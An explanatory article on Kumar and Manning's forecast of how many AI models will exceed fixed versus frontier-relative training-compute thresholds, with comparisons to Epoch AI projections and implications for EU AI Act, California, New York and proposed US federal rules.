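# Iyngkarran Kumar on fixed and relative compute thresholds for AI regulation

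## The two kinds of threshold and what the forecast found

Some AI laws apply only to models that took more than a set amount of computation to train. The European Union sets this threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and the US AI Diffusion Framework set one at 10^26. These thresholds are fixed, but developers train larger models every year, so more and more models exceed them. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will do so up to the end of 2028. They also examined a relative threshold, which rises with the largest model in existence, and found that it would capture a roughly steady number of models each year. They present it as an option with a possibly useful property, but don't recommend it.

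Iyngkarran Kumar, of the University of Edinburgh, was a 2025 Winter Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an AI policy research institute. Sam Manning is a researcher there.

### Training compute as a first filter

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres. Its rated speed is 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week it can perform about 1.9×10^20 FLOP. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 would take ten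 times as many chips or ten times as long.

Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run. They call their rental price rather optimistic, and the estimates exclude staff and all the experiments before the final run.

Compute totals are large and far apart, so people in the field compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. A model "within 1 OOM of the largest" used at least a tenth of the largest model's compute.

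Regulators want to know how much harm a model could do, but finding out is slow and expensive, so compute serves as a stand-in. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute that goes into a model and the size of its prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. A developer can also estimate the compute of a training run before it starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has every reason to do so when the run costs millions. A regulator can therefore know which models to look at before anyone releases them, which a test of the finished model doesn't allow. The company that rents out the chips can also confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code or data.

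Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as little more than a first filter. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, including capability tests, and the test results would determine which precautions the developer must take. They consider compute alone a "very crude proxy for risk", though how crude is still disputed.

After the main training run (pre-training), developers usually train the model further to make it more useful, and it is not obvious whether the definition should count this fine-tuning toward the total. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because many companies may fine-tune the same model, but a recital of the EU AI Act includes it. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, so the choice mattered only for models very close to a threshold.

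### A line that stays and a line that moves

A fixed threshold, which Kumar and Manning call "absolute", is a legal trigger set at a constant amount of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP. A relative threshold, which they call "frontier-connected", is set by its distance from the largest training run to date. "Frontier" is the field's word for the most advanced models at a given time.

Kumar and Manning give an example of a relative rule that, for three months, covers any model larger than, or within one order of magnitude of, the largest model at the start of that period. Suppose the largest model on 1 January used 5×10^25 FLOP. The threshold is then 5×10^24 FLOP until the end of March, and the rule covers every new model at or above it. On 1 April the regulator checks again and raises the threshold if someone has trained a larger model.

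That wording fixes the reference point for three months, so developers have a known number to plan around even if a rival breaks the record during that time. It also explicitly includes larger models, because a model twenty times the size of the old record is not "within" one order of magnitude of it and would otherwise be exempt.

The largest training run of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5×10^25 FLOP, which put the relative threshold at 5×10^24. Eleven of that year's models exceeded it, but only four exceeded the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25. The other seven would have been covered by a relative threshold but not by the EU's.

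This count is retrospective and compares models with the largest training run of the whole year. A rule applied in real time with three-month periods would have used a smaller run for comparison during most of 2023, because Gemini Ultra only appeared in December. The threshold would therefore have been lower and, if anything, would have captured more than eleven models.

The relative threshold is a tenth of the largest training run's compute, so it equals the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP when the largest run reaches 10^26 FLOP. The relative rule is stricter than the EU's until then and looser afterwards.

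Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, reports in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the first model in its data above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. In its list of models above 10^25, Epoch AI estimates Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26. No earlier model with a compute figure in that list is larger than Gemini Ultra. By these estimates, the relative threshold stayed the same for over a year, then rose with a single release from half the EU's threshold to more than four times it.

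The same list shows roughly how much looser the relative rule then became. It gives compute figures for 25 models through about mid-2025, all at or above the EU's threshold. Only six meet a threshold set at a tenth of Grok-3's compute, including Grok-3 itself. Two of the six, Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, exceed it by less than 10%.

Margins like that are too uncertain to rely on heavily because many developers do not publish their compute, and Epoch AI often has to estimate it from a model's test scores. When tested on models whose compute is known, this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models may or may not be above 10^25.

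More recently, Epoch AI has given Grok 4, at roughly 5×10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. That estimate also relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. If it is correct, the relative threshold is now 5×10^25 FLOP, the same as the training compute of Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023. Gemini Ultra would only just qualify, though it is still five times over the EU's threshold. The relative threshold is still stricter than a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and will be until someone trains a model with 10^27.

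### The numbers

Kumar and Manning simulated the years 2025 to 2028 a thousand times, drawing on past trends in compute and in how developers divide it among models. The table gives the median of those runs, with 90% intervals (5th to 95th percentile) in brackets.

| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP (running total at year's end) | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
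| Above 10^26 FLOP (running total at year's end) | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| Within 1 OOM of the largest (new models that year; intervals for the four years run from 6 to 35) | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The table's rows measure different things. The figures for 10^25 and 10^26 are running totals of every model that has ever crossed the threshold, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, while those for the relative threshold cover only one year's releases. Comparing the 2028 figures directly, 165 against 15, misleadingly makes the fixed threshold look eleven times as broad.

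Subtracting each total from the next gives a fairer comparison. The forecast has about 32 new models crossing 10^25 in 2026, about 40 in 2027 and about 48 in 2028. (The difference between two medians only approximates the median difference, but it is close enough for this purpose.) In 2028, then, the EU's threshold would cover about 48 new models and the relative threshold about 15, a ratio of roughly three. The gap is still large, and it widens every year because the relative count hardly changes. From 2026 to 2028, the EU's threshold would cover about 120 new models and the relative threshold about 46.

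The yearly count is the figure to use for estimating how many new files a regulator will receive in a given year. The running total is the better guide to how many models might need attention at once, if duties continue for as long as a model is in use.

In their abstract for a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, Kumar and Manning describe the growth above the fixed thresholds as superlinear but subexponential. In the 10^25 row, growth is superlinear because the total rises by a larger amount each year. It is subexponential because the percentage increase falls from 71% in 2026 to 52% in 2027 and 41% in 2028, whereas exponential growth would keep it constant.

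Raising the fixed threshold to 10^26 delays the growth in the number of models captured, but the yearly increase still gets larger. The total is much smaller at first, 7 at the end of 2025, then rises by about 17 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. The relative threshold captures nearly the same number of new models in 2026, 15, but by 2028 the fixed threshold captures more than twice as many as the relative one.

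### How far to trust them

The intervals are wide. For 10^25 in 2028, 5% of simulated runs end below 103 models and 5% end above 306, and the upper end is much further from the median than the lower end. For the relative threshold, the interval runs from 6 to 35 models, so "stable" describes only the middle of the forecast. It would not be surprising if an actual year brought half or twice as many models as the median.

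Epoch AI published its own forecast a month later, and the two agree fairly well on the fixed thresholds. Epoch AI expected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24 at the end of 2026. It expected about 10 in its pessimistic scenario for AI investment and about 80 in its optimistic one. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because both teams used Epoch AI's data on past models, so a flaw in that data would push both forecasts the same way.

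The 10^26 figures may be too high. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. The disclosure covers only one company, and a few of its models may still have been very large. But Anthropic is one of the few developers one would expect to train models above 10^26 FLOP, and if its rivals are in a similar position, the true total for the end of 2026 could be well below 24.

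The two forecasts differ more on the relative threshold. Epoch AI projected the number of models each year that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute by extending the trend since 2010, over which that number has grown by about 11% a year. This gives 11 such models in 2030, which implies about nine in 2028. Kumar and Manning forecast 15 for 2028, though nine is within their interval. Epoch AI calls the historical trend weak, and its alternative scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 models near the frontier.

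## Why one count climbs and the other stays level

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models by projecting how much compute developers will have, then working out how many models of each size they could train with it. They apply both kinds of threshold to the same simulated models, so the difference between the two counts must come from a few assumptions about how developers divide their compute.

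### From a pool of compute to a number of models

The simulation starts with the total compute used for all AI work. Kumar and Manning assume that this grows about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with the lower one given three times the weight. Only part of the total is used to train models that developers release, because companies also need compute for experiments and for serving customers. Kumar and Manning set that share at 40%, falling to 30% in 2027.

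They then use two numbers to divide the training compute among models. The largest model share (LMS) is the fraction of a year's total training compute for released models that goes into the largest one. They draw it from a range of 0.05 to 0.5.

The other number, k, describes how compute is spread over models of different sizes. Models up to a fraction m of the largest model's size together get a share m^k of the compute, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models up to a tenth of the largest model's size get a tenth of the compute, and models up to a hundredth of its size get a hundredth. The share for models up to a tenth of the largest model's size is about 13% if k is 0.9 and about 8% if k is 1.1. In every case, most of the compute goes to a few very large models.

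These patterns come from the Notable Models dataset, Epoch AI's database of models that meet criteria such as citations, cost, use or record performance. Kumar and Manning fitted them to data from 2017 to 2023.

### The level count

A short calculation shows why the relative threshold captures a steady number of models. The calculation follows from the paper's assumptions and builds on a worked example of the LMS in an appendix, but it isn't in the paper itself.

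If developers use 3×10^27 FLOP in a year to train released models, with an LMS of 0.16 and k equal to 1, the largest model uses 0.16 of the total, or 4.8×10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok-3. Models within 1 OOM of the largest get 90% of the compute, or 2.7×10^27 FLOP. A typical model in that band, halfway between its ends on a logarithmic scale, uses about 0.32 times as much compute as the largest, or 1.5×10^26 FLOP. Dividing 2.7×10^27 by 1.5×10^26 gives 18 models.

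Now make the total ten times larger. The largest model becomes ten times larger, the typical one does too, and the answer is 18 again. With T for total training compute, the count is

0.9 × T ÷ (0.316 × LMS × T) ≈ 2.85 ÷ LMS

and T cancels out.

An LMS of 0.16 is the geometric middle of Kumar and Manning's range, roughly three times the bottom and a third of the top. At that value the formula gives 18 models a year, near the 14 to 16 in their simulation. At about 0.1, the LMS in 2024, the formula gives 28 and the simulation 31. The formula simplifies by using a single typical model size. Adding up models of every size gives 2.3 ÷ LMS instead, or 14 models at 0.16 and 23 at 0.1. Both versions are close enough to the simulation to show what drives the count.

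Neither the growth of compute nor the share that goes to training affects the relative count. The value of k has little effect, since moving it from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the number of models in the top OOM by about 3%. The remaining factor is the LMS, which Kumar and Manning draw from the same range every year. The relative count stays level because they assume that the LMS and k keep the same distributions, and nothing else in the simulation could have given it a trend.

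Uncertainty about the LMS is also enough on its own to produce the forecast's wide interval for the relative count, 6 to 35 models. The two ends of the LMS range correspond to about 6 and 57 models.

More concentration would lower the count. If one company put half of all the training compute for released models into a single run, only five or six models would be within 1 OOM of the largest. More competitors would raise the count. If ten companies each trained a model of similar size, the LMS could be no higher than 0.1, and the count would be between 20 and 30. A lasting shift in either direction would make the count under the relative threshold rise or fall over time. For example, if the LMS fell from 0.2 to 0.1 over four years, the number of models captured would double.

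The historical evidence for a constant LMS is mixed. Epoch AI found no clear trend since 2010 in how developers spread compute over models, although the distribution varied a lot between years. But the number of models near the largest training run rose quickly between 2019 and 2024. The median since 2010 is only three a year, while Kumar and Manning's range for the LMS barely allows a count below five.

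Epoch AI's projection also provides a check on the formula. In its median scenario, all of a year's training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest run, so the LMS is 0.2. With that value, the formula's two versions give 12 and 14 models near the frontier, while Epoch AI projects 11 for 2030.

### The climbing count

With k equal to 1, the second OOM below the largest model contains as many models as the first. It gets a tenth as much compute, but each model in it uses only a tenth as much. This pattern repeats in each lower OOM. Each year's new models are therefore spread evenly, about 15 to an OOM, and the number above a fixed threshold depends on how many OOMs lie between the threshold and the largest model.

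That distance grows every year. A 4.1-fold increase is about 0.6 OOM, so each year should bring about nine (0.6 × 15) more new models above the threshold than the year before. Kumar and Manning's medians for 10^25 imply 22 new models in 2025, with yearly additions then rising by ten, eight and eight. The 2027 cut in the training share may explain some of the slowdown, since it reduces that year's largest run by about 0.12 OOM.

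The forecast count grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially because the number added each year rises by a steady amount, which makes the running total grow roughly with the square of time.

The same reasoning predicts the count for the higher threshold. Since 10^26 is one OOM above 10^25, it should capture about 15 fewer new models each year, and it does:

| New models implied by the medians | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
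|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| The same, minus 15 | 7 | 17 | 25 | 33 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |

The delay from raising a fixed threshold tenfold is therefore about 20 months, the time the largest run takes to grow by one OOM.

The LMS also affects the number of models above a fixed threshold, though less strongly. A lower LMS puts more models in each order of magnitude of compute, but it also makes the largest model smaller and therefore closer to the threshold.

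### How well the inputs hold up

An error in the growth rate would change the fixed counts but not the relative one. The lower of the two growth estimates, 3.4-fold a year, comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. This estimate is for the leading AI company and combines 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI compute with about 1.5-fold annual growth in the company's share of that stock.

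Applying that figure to all AI compute is questionable. It is also hard to reconcile with an unchanging LMS, because if one company's share of the world's compute rises by half every year, one would expect the largest model's share of training compute to rise too. That needn't happen, since several leading companies could gain share together while the others lose it. If the largest model's share did rise, the relative threshold would capture fewer models each year.

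More recent estimates suggest that 4.1-fold is too high for AI compute as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute grew about threefold in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But a fixed threshold applies to individual training runs, and the compute used in the largest runs has grown faster. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated growth of four- to fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and it now estimates about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. At 2.5-fold growth, the number of models added above a fixed threshold each year would rise by about six a year instead of nine. At fivefold, it would rise by ten or eleven.

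The largest known training run has recently grown much more slowly than 4.1-fold a year. In September 2026 it was still Grok 4, which used barely more compute than Grok-3, from February 2025. At 4.1-fold a year from Grok-3, the largest run would have reached about 4×10^27 FLOP by then. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it, and Epoch AI says it has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

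Developers might also have chosen to hold back. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting large amounts of compute into experiments to find more efficient training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said they want to get the algorithms right before paying for a long run. Grok 4 was a cautionary case because its developer trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

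The two kinds of threshold would differ much less if the largest training run stayed at 5×10^26 FLOP. The distance to 10^25 would stay at 1.7 orders of magnitude, and the fixed threshold would also capture a steady number of new models, about 25 a year.

The 40% training share looks too high as well. It also comes from Dean, who calls it a best guess and estimates it for OpenAI alone. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments, with less than half left for final training runs. If that pattern continued into 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. Cutting the share from 40% to 20%, with total compute unchanged, would make the largest run 0.3 OOM smaller and remove four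 or five models a year from the fixed counts.

### Testing the forecast

Kumar and Manning checked their method by comparing its output with the actual number of models from 2020 to 2023. This is a weak test of how well the method predicts, because they fitted it to data from 2017–2023, which includes those years.

Epoch AI tested its own projection more strictly by fitting the trends only to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. Its predictions were off by an average of 5 models across four high thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. Even this test was slightly easier than the real projection, because Epoch AI extended the trend in compute instead of deriving it from investment and hardware.

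Such a test would not reveal gaps in the data. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the dataset misses smaller models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 met its notability criteria, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Coverage is much better near the frontier, where a model usually qualifies as notable on cost or performance alone.

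This matters more each year for a fixed threshold. The forecast implies that the largest model in 2028 will be about 3 OOM above 10^25, so models just over the EU's threshold will be small for their time, and many may never enter the dataset. The forecast of 165 models above the threshold could then be well below the actual number. The relative count avoids this problem because it covers only the top OOM, so the true gap between the two counts could be wider than the forecast suggests.

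Many of the compute figures are also rough. Epoch AI grades the estimates in its *Data on AI Models* by reliability. The best are accurate to within a factor of 3, the middle grade to within 10 and the worst to within 30. The whole band that the relative threshold covers is a factor of 10 wide, as large as the possible error in a middle-grade estimate.

Kumar and Manning also reran the simulation under different assumptions. The 2028 median for models above 10^25 then ranged from 137 to 359, compared with 165 in the main forecast. The range extends much further above the main forecast than below it. By the arithmetic above, the total would be well over 200 if the LMS stayed at its 2024 value of about 0.1.

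### A second projection and the counts so far

Epoch AI projects the compute used in the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and the length of the run, which gives growth of 4.6-fold a year. It then assumes that the total number of notable models per year grows 18% annually, and distributes those models by compute below the largest run, following the historical pattern. Kumar and Manning's simulation instead derives the number of models from the compute budget.

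Epoch AI finds the same pattern of growth above fixed thresholds. For 10^26, Epoch AI expects about 10 models by the start of 2026, while Kumar and Manning expect 7. The forecasts are still fairly close a year later, but by the start of 2028 Epoch AI expects 80 models and Kumar and Manning expect 47. Epoch AI expects the frontier to move faster, and each order of magnitude of compute contains more models as the yearly number of models grows.

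Epoch AI projects 235 models above 10^26 by 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. It found that training all the models in its first version would take more electricity than would be available, so it lowered the assumed cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion. Kumar and Manning's forecast stops at 2028, before the electricity limit would matter most.

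Epoch AI's list contained 33 models at or above 10^25 in mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 23 at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, and the midpoint of 34 is very close to Epoch AI's count. But most of the 33 models were already out when Kumar and Manning published in April 2025, and the true number could be as high as 55, counting the 22 borderline models that Epoch AI could not rule out.

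Epoch AI hasn't updated the list since, so there is no comparable count for the end of 2025 or for 2026. Reaching 45 by the end of 2025 would have taken 12 more models in six months, or two a month, the same pace Epoch AI estimated for 2024. Going from there to 77 by the end of 2026 would take almost three a month.

The list has two models above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and adding Grok 4 makes three, fewer than the 7 that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2025. It is also uncertain whether Claude Opus 4 exceeds 10^26. Epoch AI calls its estimate of 1.5×10^26 speculative and gives a range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, and Anthropic has since said that outside estimates of its training compute tend to be too high. Undisclosed models could make up the difference, but the public record doesn't yet show the 10^26 count climbing as it does in either forecast.

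## What the forecast means for EU and US rules

Kumar and Manning say that as the number of models above a fixed threshold grows, regulators may not have enough staff to check them all, and more developers may face duties that lawmakers designed for a few. They suggest that governments could either lighten the duties for less risky models while hiring more staff, or narrow the rules to cover fewer models.

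Raising a fixed threshold or replacing it with a relative one narrows the scope of the rules. This costs the regulator little, but developers no longer have to report on the models that drop out. Keeping those models in scope costs money every year, and that cost will keep rising if the forecast is right.

### How the EU rule works

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities unless its provider, usually the developer, shows otherwise.

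The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, for which it has recruited 60 independent experts.

Providers of models in this class must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. These duties last for the model's whole life and add to the rules for all general-purpose models, which cover documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to enforce all these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

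Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate a model's compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is not among the most advanced, and should support this with test results or forecasts of them. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't accept the argument that the provider has already made the model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of what the law requires of models in the class.

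The Commission expects the bar for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, and it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. In 2023, when the largest model had used 5×10^25 FLOP, a provider would have had little chance of getting a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP removed from the class. In 2028, the provider would have a good case, because the same model would have used about 1/500 of the compute of the largest model in the forecast.

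The EU already combines a fixed trigger with a relative test, but the test creates work for the regulator. The forecast implies that roughly 33 of the new models that cross 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will use less than a tenth of the training compute of the largest model, and their providers might object. The Commission would have to assess each objection, hear the provider and give its reasons before rejecting it.

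### Whether the EU could adopt a relative threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It would do this through a delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative process. The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower the threshold, because they produce the same capability with less compute. More efficient hardware can be a reason to raise it, because large runs become cheaper and more models cross the threshold.

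The Act's wording does not limit the Commission to replacing one number with another. A relative threshold would also fit the purpose of the class, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission says the aim of updating the threshold is to keep singling out those models. Its guidelines already use a ratio to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

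There are reasonable arguments against this reading. The threshold in Article 51 is an amount of compute, and "amend" may mean only changing that amount. A relative threshold would also move whenever someone trained a larger model, so the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, could not object to each change as they can to a delegated act. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

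The Commission could avoid the legal doubt by periodically issuing a new numerical threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that to six. At the forecast's growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, the largest run would grow about 1.4-fold in three months and double in six, so the delay would be tolerable. With one update a year, the threshold would fall from a tenth of the largest run to about a fortieth before the next update. By then it would capture new models at a rate of about 24 a year instead of 15.

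Outside experts have recommended something close to this. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised the Commission to use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, raise the threshold to 10^26 immediately and review it twice a year. They also listed tying the threshold to the largest known run as one way to keep it current. Lennart Heim, who made the case for compute as a first filter in earlier work with Koessler, is a co-author. The Commission published the study but did not adopt its conclusions.

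The recommended threshold of 10^26 FLOP may not cover the number of models the experts wanted. Three models are publicly known to have probably exceeded it, which is well short of 10, while the forecast total is slightly above 20 for the end of 2026 and keeps rising after that. A relative threshold would cover a steadier number of models, which is closer to what Erben and colleagues wanted.

### Where the update stands

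The EU threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, despite more than a year of pressure to change it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states on an update in September 2025.

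In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to the other criteria for systemic risk, so compute is likely to remain the main basis for classifying models as systemic-risk for now. Two months later the Commission had not committed to an update. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

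EU lawmakers could have changed the threshold themselves in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026. They left Article 51 unchanged and kept the Commission's power to amend the threshold. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

More recently, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have called for stronger enforcement in an open letter, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the compute figures.

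### Models counted and models regulated

Kumar and Manning warn that their forecast does not directly predict how many models will be regulated. When they wrote in April 2025, several questions about the Act's scope were open. The Commission answered most of them in guidelines three months later.

The Act covers only models on the EU market, so the forecast is too high if it includes models sold only elsewhere, for example in China. Wherever the developer is based, the European Commission counts a model as on the EU market if people there can download it or if someone builds it into an app available there. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so the overcount may be smaller than it first appears.

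Kumar and Manning were unsure whether image and video generators count as general-purpose models. The Commission says that models that turn text into images or video can count if they can handle a wide range of tasks. A large model that only forecasts the weather or plays chess does not count, however much compute it used.

The Commission also treats everything a provider builds on one main training run, including later versions, as a single model. A list of releases may count several such versions separately and so overstate the number of regulated models.

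A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model in the systemic-risk class, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning had worried that adding software around a model might count as creating a new one, which would have multiplied the number of regulated models. Adding software normally wouldn't meet this test, and the Commission thinks few modifications currently do.

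Kumar and Manning's forecast counts only released models, but the Act also covers some models that companies keep in-house, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Commission considers a model used only internally to be on the market if it is essential to a service for others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU.

In addition to the training run, the legal measure of compute counts fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material produced by other models), so a model that outsiders estimate at just below 10^25 may legally be above it.

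The Act applies to models that were already on the market in August 2025, though Kumar and Manning thought it might not. Providers of these models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, all those still on sale in the EU will come under full enforcement that day, so the regulator's workload will jump in a way that a smooth yearly forecast doesn't show.

### The EU's staff

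The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the unit that evaluates them had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Excluding older models, the forecast implies that roughly 40 models above 10^25 FLOP would be under full enforcement at the end of 2026, or about one for each member of the unit. If all 165 forecast models were in scope at the end of 2028 and the unit stayed the same size, each person would have four or five.

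That comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Providers do most of the testing themselves, and the AI Office checks their work. A company's models often share safety procedures, and old models go out of use. The Commission has also reduced its work through a voluntary code of practice. It mainly monitors whether providers that sign the code keep to it, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

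However, properly checking a frontier model could take several specialists weeks, and the unit also has to deal with incidents. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI products that companies build on their own models, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The same law entitles the office to "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget process.

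### The 10^26 threshold in the United States

US rules have mostly used a threshold ten times the EU's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and the Commerce Department could update both figures. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a month before the release of the first model known to have exceeded 10^26.

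The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department published that same January, used 10^26 for a different purpose. The framework set export controls on advanced chips and on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most powerful closed models. Commerce could adjust this threshold too. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rules. On 13 May, less than three weeks after Kumar and Manning published their forecast, the department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

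State law still uses the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model of this size, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. From 2027 a state agency will recommend changes to these definitions each year, but the legislature must enact them.

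New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue threshold of $500 million. Developers above the revenue threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028.

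A revenue floor limits the number of companies with the heavier duties, even if the number of models grows quickly. Kumar and Manning forecast that the yearly number of new models above 10^26 will double between 2026 and 2028. If the same eight large companies trained all of them, California would receive twice as many reports on individual models but still only eight safety frameworks. A regulator that mainly reviews companies would notice little of this growth.

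The floor's drawback is that revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. A start-up could pay the roughly $70 million in chip rental for a 10^26 run with investors' money while earning almost nothing. The floor is also fixed, and more AI companies will pass $500 million, so the number of companies covered should rise too, though probably more slowly than the number of models.

Congress is considering three bills that would create a federal regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let the regulator change that figure by rule, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). It also set heavier duties for larger developers and required the largest to hire licensed private auditors. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so these details may have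 changed.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with the two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Every new model above the threshold would then need a decision, so a shortage of staff would delay products as well as inspections. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both leave testing to independent organisations, which is one way to add capacity without hiring more officials. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.

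The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities or inputs. Compute is one of those inputs, so a limit could slow growth in the number of models above a fixed threshold. If the largest run doubled each year instead of growing 4.1-fold, the number of new models above the threshold would rise by four or five a year instead of nine.

None of the three bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in early 2027, those parts would start in the second half of 2028. In the forecast, the number of models above 10^26 rises from 47 to 81 during 2028.

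## Arguments for and against a relative threshold

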